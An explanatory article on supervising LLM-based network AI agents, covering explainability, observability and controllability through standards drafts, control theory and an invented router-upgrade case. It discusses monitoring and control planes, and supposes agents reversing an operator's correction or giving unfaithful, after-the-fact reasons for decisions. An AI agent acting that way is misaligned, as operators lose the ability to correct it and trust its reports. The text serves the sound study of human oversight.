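# Explainability, observability and controllability in human interaction with network AI agents

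## Network AI agents and the operators who supervise them

A communication network carries calls, messages and internet traffic through thousands of devices, which engineers have to set up correctly and keep working. They once did this by typing commands into each device, and later by writing programs that sent the same commands faster. Network companies have now begun to give some of this work to network AI agents. A network AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots), that takes a goal for a network, plans steps towards it and uses tools to carry them out, with limited human direction. It might trace the cause of a fault, write a new configuration or move traffic off a failing link.

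Operators, the people responsible for running the network, are still accountable for the result. They need to learn why an agent reached a decision (explainability), work out what it is doing from the signals and records it produces (observability), and bring it and the network into a state they choose in time (controllability). How well they can do this depends a good deal on how networks already work and where an agent fits among the older systems.

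### Running a network

Routers are the main devices that move traffic. A router receives data in small packets and forwards each one over a link that leads towards its destination. Mobile networks also have radio base stations, which make up the radio access network (RAN), and central systems, called the core, which manage subscribers and their sessions.

Every device has a configuration, the list of settings that governs its behaviour. One of those settings is the routing metric, a number assigned to a link. Routers add up the metrics along each available path and prefer the path with the lowest total. An engineer can therefore move traffic off a link by raising its metric, without disconnecting the link.

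Devices also send telemetry, such as traffic on each link, error counts, delays and alarms, to the network operations centre. Operators there watch the network day and night, deal with faults, and make or approve changes. A controller usually sits between the centre and the devices; it is a program that maintains a model of the network and sends configuration to many devices at once.

NETCONF gives programs a common way to read and change the configuration of equipment from different makers. It is a protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. YANG is the companion language for describing a device's settings. A YANG model arranges the settings in a tree and gives each one a name, a type and a range of permitted values. To change a metric, a program sends a NETCONF message with the metric's place in the tree and the new value, and the device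 checks that value against the model before accepting it. The check catches malformed values but not unwise ones, such as a valid metric high enough to divert all traffic away from the router.

Network companies are therefore wary of even small changes. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff usually review the design and assess every impact before a change, then make test calls, monitor traffic and check table entries by hand. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, and is not a standard.

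### Scripts, closed loops and agents

Older forms of automation include scripts and closed loops. A script runs a fixed list of commands. A closed loop repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target and applies a correction, as when a controller shifts traffic each time a link passes a set load. In both cases, an engineer decides in advance what will happen. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an alliance of mobile network companies, finds that such automation works well for repetitive tasks with clear boundaries. But when a problem falls outside the rules, staff have to reassess the situation and rewrite the workflow or add a script.

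A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this delegation and contrasts it with ordinary use of a machine, where a human drives every step. A conventional controller needs exact parameters, such as a bandwidth figure or a queue number. The agent proposed in *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would accept "Ensure optimal experience for VPN users" (a VPN is a private network that runs over shared lines) and turn it into technical targets that it can verify. But an agent built on an LLM is less predictable than a script because it may take different steps towards the same goal each time, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

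In an invented example, an operator asks an agent to take core router R7 out of service from 02:00 to 04:00 for an upgrade, and to keep voice delay under 30 milliseconds (ms) throughout. The agent plans to raise the routing metrics on R7's 12 links so that traffic stops crossing the router. That will move 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) of traffic, most of it through router R9.

A script could raise the same 12 metrics at 02:00, but it would do so even if R9 had lost a link at 01:50, unless its author had planned for that case. The agent can check R9 first and change the plan. However, the operator's request mentions neither metrics nor R9. The agent chose both, so the operator has to judge choices that no person made.

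Older automation is still needed alongside agents. NGMN expects agents to call on controllers and closed loops as tools, particularly in radio networks, where some loops have to respond within 10 ms to 1 second. LLMs are too slow for that because they write out their reasoning piece by piece. Wu and colleagues list this delay among the unsolved problems of their architecture, and also report that agents often navigate complex YANG trees incorrectly and produce wrong configuration logic. A YANG model gives the type and range of a metric, but may contain little information an LLM can use to tell how an increase in that metric affects the network.

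### The agent and its task agents

In the architecture draft, the network AI agent is a long-lived program that is continuously aware of its network. It divides a goal into tasks and hands them to task agents, each of which specialises in one kind of work, such as writing configurations or diagnosing faults. Some task agents run permanently, for example to look for anomalies over long periods. The network AI agent creates others for a single job, and the system destroys them when the job is done. After that, an operator can find out what they did only from the records that remain. In simple cases, the draft allows one agent with a set of tools to do everything.

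Chains of agents can be longer than this. NGMN describes a fault case that starts with a customer's complaint. An agent with a view of the whole network passes the problem to an agent for the radio network, which delegates to agents below it and returns a probable cause with limited confidence. The first agent then consults the core network's agent, which may identify a different cause, and the first agent has to resolve the conflict. The network company remains accountable for every action the agents take.

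Agents can also cause harm together even when each behaves correctly. Suppose a second agent takes R9 out of service at 02:00 on the same night. Each plan would be sound alone, but together they remove the path that the R7 plan relies on. The problem statement by Wu and colleagues lists this kind of failure among those that existing risk procedures cannot detect or contain.

Zhao and colleagues describe placing the agent either inside the controller or beside it as a separate system. A separate agent can direct several controllers from different makers, which suits a large mixed network. However, the agent and a controller may send conflicting configurations to the same device, and the agent may reason from data that arrived late. For the separate arrangement, Zhao and colleagues advise that the agent should interpret, analyse and decide, while the controller keeps the authority to validate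 changes and apply them. This also helps supervision, because conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can predict, makes the last check before the network changes.

### From request to change

The architecture draft sets out a four-step workflow for configuration changes, and the R7 request fits it well.

1. **Intent.** The operator describes the change in ordinary language, with its aims and requirements. A statement of this sort, which gives the wanted result and leaves the method open, is called an intent. For R7 it consists of the router, the two-hour window and the 30 ms limit.

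2. **Plan.** The network AI agent first verifies who is asking and whether that person may make this type of change. It then uses an LLM to interpret the request and splits the work into generating, validating and distributing a configuration, with a task agent for each. The generation agent drafts the new settings, and may offer several plans. One plan for R7 might raise all 12 metrics together and another might go link by link.

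3. **Trial.** The validation agent tests the draft on a network digital twin, a software model of the live network. The test covers the form and meaning of the configuration and the applications and resources that it would affect. If the plan fails, the twin may return a suggested fix along with its report.

4. **Approval and execution.** The agent submits a change plan to the operator, who can accept it or send it back with comments. After acceptance, the distribution agent applies the configuration to the real devices, through NETCONF for example. The agent then goes on collecting data to see whether the change had the effect it was meant to have.

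For R7, the trial is the best chance to find out that R9's links would fill up and push voice delay past 30 ms. But the trial is reliable only if the twin's data is accurate. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that uses outdated configuration data and recommends checking an interface that does not exist. If the twin still included capacity that R9 lost last week, it would pass a bad plan, and the operator would see that plan with a favourable test report attached.

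Much also depends on what the operator receives in the fourth step. For a similar workflow, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the plan contain the intended actions, affected resources, expected results and potential risks. That is a reasonable minimum. The R7 operator would learn from it that most of the traffic will cross R9, though perhaps not why the agent chose R9 over another route.

The draft requires operator approval less firmly than its numbered steps suggest. Wu and colleagues write that the agent "may" submit its plan to the operator, and they foresee advanced systems that repair faults automatically. They are stricter about high-risk operations. Every change request, from a person or an agent, needs fresh authentication. Bulk deletions and changes to core routes need approval from a second account with high privileges. Risky configurations should be applied to a very small part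 of the network first, and the system should undo them within milliseconds if the measurements look abnormal.

The R7 plan is a core route change, so it would need the second approval. The small-scale trial suits it less well. If the agent raises the metric on only one link, some of that link's traffic may move to R7's other eleven links, and the operator would then learn little about how R9 will cope with the full load.

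### In the loop, on the loop

An operator is *in the loop* when the agent has to wait for approval before it takes a step, so no metric on R7 changes until the operator agrees. An operator is *on the loop* when the agent proceeds by itself while the operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In that case, the metrics start to rise at 02:00 and the operator has to notice if voice delay climbs.

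Each arrangement has a drawback. NGMN lists human approval of major decisions among the causes of slow fault repair today. Watching the agents protects the network only if the person can see and understand the trouble before the damage is done, and agents act much faster than people read. In their problem statement, Wu and colleagues call this mismatch between machine-speed execution and human-speed oversight structural. They add that passing everything up to a person is usually impractical because of the volume of data.

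TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, grades networks from level 0 to level 5 by how much of their operation is automated. Zhao and colleagues summarise the grades roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatic | All the work |
| 1 | Supplies tools such as dashboards and alarms | Make every decision |
| 2 | Runs single tasks and scripts | Start each task |
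| 3 | Automates part of the work under predefined policies and reports exceptions | Write the rules and monitor |
| 4 | Analyses, decides and acts on intents | State the intents and step in when the system fails |
| 5 | Runs and improves itself | Nothing, in principle |

According to NGMN, most network companies are at level 2 or 3, and level 4 is their next target. The move from level 3 to level 4 largely shifts people from being in the loop to being on the loop, but these terms are used inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues label both levels "human-in-the-loop", although at level 4 a person intervenes only when the system fails. Wu and colleagues do the reverse in the architecture draft, placing human approval under the heading "human on the loop". A supplier's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little unless the supplier specifies which actions wait for a person's decision.

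A company can also run a system below the level of autonomy it is capable of. To build trust, NGMN recommends starting a level 4 system under level 3 supervision and giving it more autonomy as it proves reliable. This requires interfaces where operators can state intents, approve proposals and intervene, but NGMN reports that many of these do not exist yet. It also finds that current frameworks do not adequately cover how engineers should receive, check and override an agent's decisions while it is running.

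### ICON's three layers

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is ICON, a set of 2026 Internet-Drafts on intervention, control and observability for autonomous agents. The drafts are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted. *Architecture and Requirements for Autonomous Agent Observability, Control and Intervention* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) divides supervision into three layers.

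Human oversight is the top layer. Operators set policies and limits, answer questions that agents refer to them, order emergency stops and comment on finished work. They would seldom write machine commands and could instead use ordinary language, which the layer below turns into structured signals.

The agent supervisory plane is a software layer that monitors and regulates agents on the operators' behalf. It receives data about the agents' behaviour, converts policies into rules that agents can apply, and issues commands in an emergency. A network company could build it into its existing management systems, buy it as a separate platform, or assign its functions to a supervising agent.

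The agent enforcement plane, where the agents run, is at the bottom. The agents reach network devices only through a layer of tools, which includes the NETCONF software. The plane can enforce policy before a task begins, before an agent calls a tool or acts on the network, and before the agent delivers its final answer.

Agents send observability data up to the supervisory plane. The plane sends down control signals, which set limits before an agent acts, and intervention signals, which pause, stop or correct an agent at work. An agent can also escalate a decision to someone with more authority. In the draft, it does this when a situation is ambiguous, policies conflict or its confidence in a decision falls below a set threshold. The task then stops until the operator approves, rejects or modifies the pending actions.

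On the night of the R7 upgrade, the supervisory plane would send the agent the 30 ms limit on voice delay as a control signal before 02:00. The agent would report each metric change as it made it. If voice delay approached the limit with half the links done, the supervisory plane could pause the agent, either automatically or on the operator's order.

The separation lets operators observe and control an agent from outside it, so they need not rely on a misbehaving program to report on and restrain itself. But it adds another point of failure. If an LLM translates the operators' words into signals, it can mistranslate them, and a supervising agent may share the weaknesses of the agents below it. The drafts leave the protocol for these signals to later work.

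### Agents in service

Agents already work in live networks. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, for example, continuously monitors radio network performance and detects anomalies. PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* presents it as an example of telecom agents that link data from different parts of a network and start fixes without waiting for human approval. The article's headline figure comes from a Google Cloud survey in which 56% of telecom executives reported agents in production. Google Cloud sells AI services, and the question covered the whole organisation, so the figure is weak evidence of how many agents are allowed to change a network.

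*AI Agents in Telecom*, trade research by TeckNexus, gives a more cautious account. None of the 50 network companies it followed has removed people from the process. Even in the most advanced group, agents handle routine work on their own, while a person can review exceptions and non-routine decisions before they take effect. The two accounts are compatible if the fixes that start without approval are routine.

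Rakuten Symphony, a supplier of network software, reports that in current practice the type of action determines whether an agent needs human approval. Agents may detect faults, reroute traffic and restart failing equipment by themselves, but they need explicit approval to change radio parameters, modify live configurations or start maintenance at a site. The R7 request shows how hard this distinction is to apply, because the agent would reroute traffic by modifying a live configuration, so its action falls into both categories.

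## What explainable, observable and controllable mean

"Observable" and "controllable" have exact meanings in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Engineers can calculate whether a system has either property before building it. Nobody can do that calculation for an agent built on an LLM, but the definitions are still a good guide to what an operator should ask for. They are also stricter than the ones software companies and standards bodies use. "Explainable" does not come from control theory, and its meaning varies more between sources than that of the other two terms.

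### Kalman's definitions

The engineer Rudolf Kalman, who developed both ideas around 1960, described a system by its state. The state is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes what the system will do next. For a linear system that moves in steps, two equations describe everything:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers. The operator's inputs are u(t), and the sensor readings are y(t). Matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure.

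The system is observable if its whole state can be worked out from a finite run of readings and the known inputs. It is controllable if, from any starting state, some input can take it to any state the operator wants in a finite time. Gilbert (1963) attributes this definition of controllability to Kalman.

Controllability and observability each have a test based on a matrix's rank, the largest number of its rows (or columns) of which none is a combination of the others. For controllability, engineers place B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when that matrix has rank n, which IEEE, the engineers' professional association, calls the Kalman rank condition. For observability, they stack C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ in a matrix, which must also have rank n.

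### A queue with two states

A router holds packets in a queue when more arrive than the outgoing link can send. Let x₁ be the backlog in packets, and let x₂ be the net arrival rate, meaning arrivals minus departures in each step. Every step adds the net rate to the backlog, and the rate stays the same until someone changes it:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)

The rows of A are therefore (1, 1) and (0, 1), and n is 2.

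Suppose the router reports only its backlog. Then C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the queue is observable. If the router reports 200 packets and then 230, the operator can calculate that the net rate is 30 packets a step, although no sensor measures it.

If the router reports only the rate, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank is 1. A reading of 30 fits an empty queue and a queue of 10,000 packets equally well. More readings do not help, because each one repeats the first.

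If an operator can change the net rate, perhaps by diverting traffic, then B is the column (0, 1) and AB is the column (1, 1). The matrix [B AB] has rank 2, so the operator can steer both the backlog and the rate. Starting from a backlog of 200 packets and a net rate of 30, the operator cuts the rate by 260, which leaves a backlog of 230 and a rate of −230 after one step. Raising the rate by 230 then brings both to zero after the second step.

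An operator who can only discard packets has B and AB both equal to (1, 0), so the rank is 1. Discarding 230 packets empties the queue for a single step. The net rate is still 30, so the operator has to discard another 30 packets at each later step to keep the queue empty.

Gilbert remarked on how similar the two definitions are, and the queue shows why. The rate affects the backlog, so it is better to measure the backlog and change the rate.

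An operator with the worse sensor and the worse input would see no change in the rate after discarding packets, and could not tell from the inputs and readings alone that there was a backlog. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved more generally that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable.

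The definition of controllability allows inputs of any size and any finite amount of time, but a real link may be unable to drain 230 packets in one step. Operators need a definition limited to the inputs and time available to them.

### From the queue to the agent

An agent's state includes its goal, its plan, the data it has collected and anything else that affects its next step. Its outputs are its messages and records. The network has its own state, which the agent changes.

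Some of the theory carries over to network agents. In the R7 example, where an agent moves traffic off a core router before an upgrade, a company might log every NETCONF message to the microsecond. The log would still not show whether the agent had relied on last week's capacity figures for R9, the router that takes most of the traffic. As with the rate meter, more readings of the same kind would not reveal what the operator needs to know.

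Control also depends on which input the operator changes. Suppose the operator dislikes the plan and lowers the metrics that the agent has just raised. If the agent still has the goal of emptying R7 by 02:00, it may treat the lowered metrics as a new fault and raise them again, because the operator has reversed the change without removing its cause. A lasting correction has to change the agent's goal, plan or permissions.

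Whether the queue passed each test also depended on its sensors and inputs, while A stayed the same. So a supplier cannot sell an "observable agent" as a finished product, because observability depends largely on which records the company collects and who can read them.

The calculation itself cannot be applied to such an agent, because nobody has a usable state equation for one. An LLM's parameters do define a computation, but it is nonlinear and has billions of parameters. The agent's next step also depends on tools, documents and other agents. The value of n is not fixed either, because the agent's working text grows with every tool result and the agent may create task agents that later disappear.

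An agent can also act differently between runs. Two readings were enough to find the queue's rate because the same state always led to the same next state. If the same request leads to R9 in one run and to a different router in the next, readings can give at best a probability. Operators therefore have to estimate both properties from repeated trials, and the answer will be a matter of degree.

An agent's account of itself is also a poor substitute for a sensor. C turns the state into a sensor reading by a fixed rule, but when an agent writes that it chose R9 for its spare capacity, it is generating more text. That text may be unfaithful, meaning it may not report what produced the decision.

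### Definitions for software and AI

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely. They call a program observable if people can investigate its problems, including unforeseen ones, from its metrics (measurements over time), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through many components). OpenTelemetry, the industry's usual standard for collecting such data, can represent an agent's whole run as one trace and each call to a model or tool as a step within it.

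This may not be enough for agents. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), another Internet-Draft, notes that conventional metrics, logs and traces can identify a failed request but often cannot show which actor introduced the failure or which earlier event was its root cause. In the ICON problem statement, Wu and colleagues object that OpenTelemetry captures how an agent carried out a task but not why. They grant that it can log every decision. But an entry such as "selected R9" doesn't give the reason for the decision.

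Standards bodies have defined the related terms for AI systems in general. The international bodies ISO and IEC jointly published two specifications, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) and *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021).

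| Source | Term | Meaning in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman | Observability | The outputs are enough to determine the whole state |
| Gilbert, quoting Kalman | Controllability | Some input takes the system from any state to any other in finite time |
| Wu and colleagues | Agent observability | People or monitoring systems can understand from telemetry what an agent is doing and why |
| Wu and colleagues | Control | Fixed limits on an agent's behaviour, set before it acts |
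| Wu and colleagues | Intervention | Emergency action on an agent after a violation, fault or risk appears |
| ISO/IEC | Controllability | A person or another outside agent can intervene in the system's functioning |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| Phillips and colleagues | Explainable AI | The system gives reasons that its audience understands and that reflect its real process, and operates only within its design and with enough confidence |

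ISO/IEC considers a system controllable only if it represents its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and accepts and executes the controller's instructions. Controllability therefore requires a form of observability, whereas Kalman defines the two properties independently.

To work around the missing state equation, ISO/IEC advises designers to divide a system's operation into a limited number of states that mean something to the business, last long enough to test and are visible to qualified people. For the R7 job, these might be planning, waiting for approval, raising metrics, paused and restored. Operators can follow five named states far more easily than the contents of an LLM. However, an agent can be correctly in the "waiting for approval" state and still have a bad plan.

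The same specification counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an agent whose state the operator cannot determine is unsafe even if it is doing nothing wrong. The specification defines an agent as out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has failed.

The word "control" can cause confusion because sources define it differently. ISO/IEC uses an engineering definition, in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with what was expected and correcting the difference. In ICON, control takes place before the agent acts. If an operator paused the R7 agent at 02:05 because voice delay was rising, ISO/IEC would class this as control, and Wu and colleagues would class it as intervention. A contract that promises "full control" of an agent should specify which definition it uses.

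### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as an umbrella term. Under its definition, whether something is explainable depends on the audience, so a plan that a routing engineer can follow may not count as explained for the night-shift worker who has to approve it.

The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's explainability specification distinguishes between related terms. An interpretation is the understanding a person reaches, with or without an explanation. A model has intrinsic interpretability if a person can follow its criteria and decision process from its structure. A short script that raises 12 metrics would qualify, but an LLM would not, even if its parameters were public, because the draft rules out structures with millions of parameters in most cases. Transparency concerns information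 about the system, such as its performance, limitations and data sources. A supplier could publish all of this and the operator could still not know why the agent chose R9.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, instead associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why, including what the decision means to the user. On R7, the "what" is that the agent raised 12 metrics at 02:00. The "how" might be that it compared the predicted load on several routers, and the "why" that R9 had enough room to keep voice delay under 30 ms. The statement about R9 counts as interpretability under NIST's definitions, explainability under ISO/IEC's and observability under Wu and colleagues'. A requirement that an agent be "explainable" can therefore be read in several ways unless a definition is given.

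The most useful distinction for an operator in the ISO/IEC draft is between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification gives sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not they affected it. Suppose the agent picked R9 because an old maintenance document named it as R7's backup. "R9 has ample spare capacity" could still be true and would justify the choice, but the operator would not learn from it that the agent will keep choosing R9 after that capacity is gone. An agent that gave only justifications could still meet the draft's definition of explainability, which accepts both kinds of reason.

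Phillips and colleagues are stricter, requiring an explanation to reflect the system's real reason or process. They call this principle explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, since the agent could correctly choose R9 but give the wrong reason for choosing it. They also acknowledge that this principle can conflict with their principle that explanations be meaningful. A detailed, accurate account may be of little use to its reader, and shortening it to make it easier to follow leaves it incomplete.

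Their fourth principle, knowledge limits, fits less well under explainability because it is about when a system should act. It requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only with sufficient confidence in its output. This resembles the ICON arrangement in which an agent escalates a decision when its confidence is low.

### ICON's categories

ICON's requirements fall under observability, control and intervention, with no category for explainability. In the November 2026 version, Wu and colleagues place an agent's reasoning text, confidence scores and evidence for a decision under observability.

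There is a reasonable case for this. The drafts specify what passes between an agent and the system that supervises it, not how the LLM works. An explanation reaches the operator over the same connection as the rest of the trajectory record, the ordered account of what the agent wrote, did and observed, so the same rules on timing, integrity and privacy can cover all of it. Keeping each reason next to the action it led to also helps an operator diagnose faults. The operator can start from a voice fault on R9, find the metric change that caused it, and then find the step at which the agent chose R9. Finally, no protocol can guarantee that a person will understand an explanation.

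The objection is that a supplier can capture everything without explaining any of it. ICON does not require, as Phillips and colleagues do, that the recipient understand the explanation. It does call for visibility into how outside information influenced the agent's reasoning, which is close to a rationale. But it also calls for evidence "justifying why" the agent made a decision, and a justification in the ISO/IEC sense might satisfy that wording. The two properties also need different tests. An engineer can check whether a record is complete by comparing it with the devices' own logs, while testing an explanation means finding out whether operators who read it can tell a sound plan from a bad one.

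On balance, the arrangement suits a protocol, but it is risky for a network company to copy the three headings into its own requirements. The company could receive excellent logs, accept the agent, and discover at the first serious fault that none of its operators can explain why the agent acted. It would do better to write separate requirements for explainability, even if the data arrives through the same channel.

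Dividing controllability into control and intervention is better justified. Control, such as a limit set before 02:00, works at machine speed even when nobody is awake. Intervention, such as a stop command, works only if a person or program notices the trouble and the connection is still up. They fail for different reasons, so a company has to test them separately.

In the draft, though, control and intervention overlap. Wu and colleagues count cancelling a running action and tightening an agent's permissions during operation as control, but they count adding constraints to an agent at work as intervention. If the operator forbids the agent at 02:05 to change the remaining six links, that order fits either category.

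When controllability is split this way rather than treated as a single property, it can also be easier to overlook whether the operator can get the network into a chosen state. An agent might stay within every limit and stop on command, yet leave R7 with six of its 12 metrics raised and its traffic divided in a way nobody planned. The draft requires rollback, but the operator does not always want the earlier state. If R7 is about to restart, restoring the old metrics would send traffic into a router that is going down.

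### Hard cases on R7

The first hypothetical agent keeps complete records but gives no explanations. Its log shows that it read the load on R9 and two other routers at 01:52 and began to raise the metrics at 02:00. The operator can follow every step and stop the work at any point. But the log would look the same whether the agent had compared spare capacity or followed the old maintenance document. In the terms of Kalman's theory, two different internal states produce identical outputs, and the difference will show only later, perhaps on a night when R9 is full. A software engineer would probably call this agent observable, but it does not meet ICON's definition because the operator cannot tell why it acted. Recording more of the same messages would not fix this.

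A different agent explains its plan well but cannot be stopped in time. Before the work starts, it reports accurately that it chose R9 for its spare capacity and that the plan will fail if R9 loses a link. The operator understands and approves. At 02:03 R9 loses a link. Its remaining links can send 400 Gbit/s, but 440 Gbit/s is arriving, so the backlog grows by 40 gigabits every second. If voice packets wait in the same queue and already spend 10 ms elsewhere on their route, the 30 ms limit leaves 20 ms for waiting. R9 can send 8 gigabits in 20 ms, and a backlog of that size builds up in 0.2 seconds.

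No person can react in 0.2 seconds. The network may still be controllable in Kalman's sense, since some input would eventually bring it back, but the operator can only repair damage already done. The stop command may also have to cross the congested links, and then the agent could be out of control in the ISO/IEC sense too. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists timely intervention as a separate component of effective oversight, alongside meaningful control, sufficient observation and adequate knowledge of what the system can do. The arithmetic for R9 supports treating time separately, since only an automatic response or a limit set in advance could have protected the calls.

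Finally, suppose that an agent stops within a second of any command, but its status shows only "running" and the network reports voice delay as a five-minute average. Delay rises to 80 ms for one minute and is 15 ms for the other four. The average is 28 ms, so the operator sees a figure below the limit and does nothing. A cautious operator might stop the agent anyway, but would be guessing without better data, and each needless stop could make the company miss its maintenance window.

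This agent could be controllable under Kalman's definition, which does not mention outputs. It is not controllable under the ISO/IEC definition, which requires the system to show its state to the controller. The ISO/IEC definition is more useful to a network company, because someone who cannot see the agent's state cannot tell when to press the stop button.

### Which property depends on which

In Kalman's theory, a system can be observable without being controllable, or controllable without being observable. The queue is observable but not controllable if the operator can read the backlog but can only discard packets. If the operator can instead read only the rate and can change it, the queue is controllable but not observable. Choosing the right input still requires knowing the state. The operator who emptied the queue in two steps chose inputs of −260 and +230 because they knew that it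 held 200 packets and was growing by 30.

For linear systems, engineers can design one part to estimate the state and another to act on the estimate. If each part is stable by itself, the combination is stable too. There is no such guarantee in general for nonlinear systems, which include LLM agents. A company that buys its monitoring from one supplier and its stop mechanism from another should therefore test the two together, including the delay each adds.

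Explainability depends on observability more than the reverse. If an agent reports that R9 had the most spare capacity, an operator can check this only against a record of the figures the agent read. Even without an explanation, the operator can use a record to see a fault and act on it. Explanations can also help with observation, because an operator who learns that the plan relies on R9's links knows which links to watch.

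Some control actions depend on explainability more than others. To stop the agent, an operator needs only a sign of trouble, such as rising voice delay, and ISO/IEC notes that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability. Correcting the agent requires knowing what went wrong. If the agent chose R9 because of an outdated capacity figure, the operator needs to update that figure. An operator who did not know this might stop and restart the agent, then see it choose R9 again.

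Limits set in advance depend less on explainability and observability while the agent is running than other forms of control do. A cap of 80% on the load of R9's links holds whether or not anyone is watching, as long as the software enforcing it has accurate measurements. Someone still has to choose the cap, which takes knowledge of both the network and the agent, and check afterwards that it held. If nobody can yet verify an agent's reasons, a network company would be sensible to set these limits first, then add measurements that reveal trouble early enough to act, and rely on the agent's explanations only after testing them.

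## Explaining an agent's decisions, and checking the explanation

The operator who has to approve the R7 plan might reasonably ask why the traffic will go through R9 rather than R4, another core router with links to the same places. It is easy to produce a plausible answer, but harder to find one that would have been different if the agent had chosen R9 for another reason.

The operator can look for one in four places.

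| Answer | Example for R7 | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning, the text an LLM writes while working towards an answer | "R9 has the most spare capacity" | Which assumptions and steps the agent wrote down before acting | It may omit or misreport what produced the choice |
| The evidence used, with sources and versions | Link loads read at 01:52, version 14 of the capacity table, an old maintenance document | What information the agent had, and how current it was | The agent may have read a document without relying on it |
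| A simple model fitted to the agent's behaviour | "If a document names a backup router, the agent picks it" | Which inputs predict the agent's choices over many cases | It can match the choices without matching the reasons |
| A trial of the alternative on the digital twin | 27 ms through R9, 34 ms through R4 | Whether R4 would have kept voice delay under 30 ms | It gives no reason for the agent's choice, and the twin may be wrong |

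These invented answers don't contradict each other. R9 is the better router tonight, and the agent would probably have picked it anyway because an old document names it. The trial may be enough for an operator who only has to approve this one change, but someone deciding whether the agent can plan such changes unsupervised needs to know about the document.

### The evidence behind a choice

ICON's requirement on reasoning and knowledge provenance (OBS-2) covers how the agent understood the request, what it inferred, how confident it was and what evidence supports its decision. The evidence is the easiest of the four to check. Wu and colleagues also require the system to track every outside source the agent retrieved, with its version number and "matching weights".

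Those weights presumably come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to give an LLM information it did not learn in training. Software searches the company's documents, scores passages by how closely they resemble the question, and adds the best matches to the LLM's prompt.

An operator can spot a bad plan from the version number of the data the agent read, without reading the agent's reasoning. Suppose R9 lost a link last week and version 15 of the capacity table reflects this. If the operator sees that the agent read version 14, they know the plan relies on capacity R9 no longer has.

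Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, another individual Internet-Draft, ask for a fuller record, which includes the LLM, prompt template and fine-tuned weights the agent used as well as the identifier, version, timestamp and scope of each document. An agent may answer the same request differently after its supplier updates the model, and without these details nobody could tell whether that had happened. The problem is older than LLM agents. *The Challenge of Zero Touch and Explainable AI* describes analysts of automated 5G networks who struggle to trace an action to the events that triggered it and the model version involved.

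The draft by Cui and colleagues also requires a "structured rationale" with every configuration, listing the main factors behind it. If the agent recommends more bandwidth, for example, the log should show whether high delay or a breached service agreement prompted the recommendation. However, the data model in the draft's appendix has fields for the configuration, a confidence score and an error reason, but not for the rationale or the evidence. A supplier could therefore implement that data model in full without telling the operator why the agent chose a configuration.

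Even a complete list of sources doesn't show which ones affected the decision. A high matching weight means that a passage resembled the search query, but the agent may still have ignored it. Engineers can test a source's effect directly by changing the evidence and running the request again. Suppose they run the R7 request on the twin 50 times with the old maintenance document and 50 times without it. The agent picks R9 in 45 runs with the document and in 20 without. The document therefore accounts for roughly 25 of the 45 choices, regardless of the reasons the agent gave.

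### Decision trees fitted to neural networks

Network researchers faced the same problem before LLM agents existed. Their controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. They produced no written reasoning, so researchers had to explain them from their behaviour.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, argued that operators want to know which inputs lead to which actions, and have little use for knowing which artificial neurons respond to what. Their system, Metis, copies a neural network's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action.

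To build the tree, Metis first records what the network does in many situations. An imperfect tree will drift into situations that the network would have avoided, so Metis then lets the network take over from there and adds its actions to the training data. Next, it resamples the data so that the tree learns the important decisions best. The chance of picking an example with state s and action a is proportional to

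V(s) − min Q(s, a′)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the network follows its usual policy, and Q(s, a′) is the expected total reward if it takes action a′ first. The minimum is over all available actions, so the difference is large where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. This happens when a video player's buffer is nearly empty, because downloading a large piece of video would freeze the picture. Finally, Metis prunes branches that add little accuracy.

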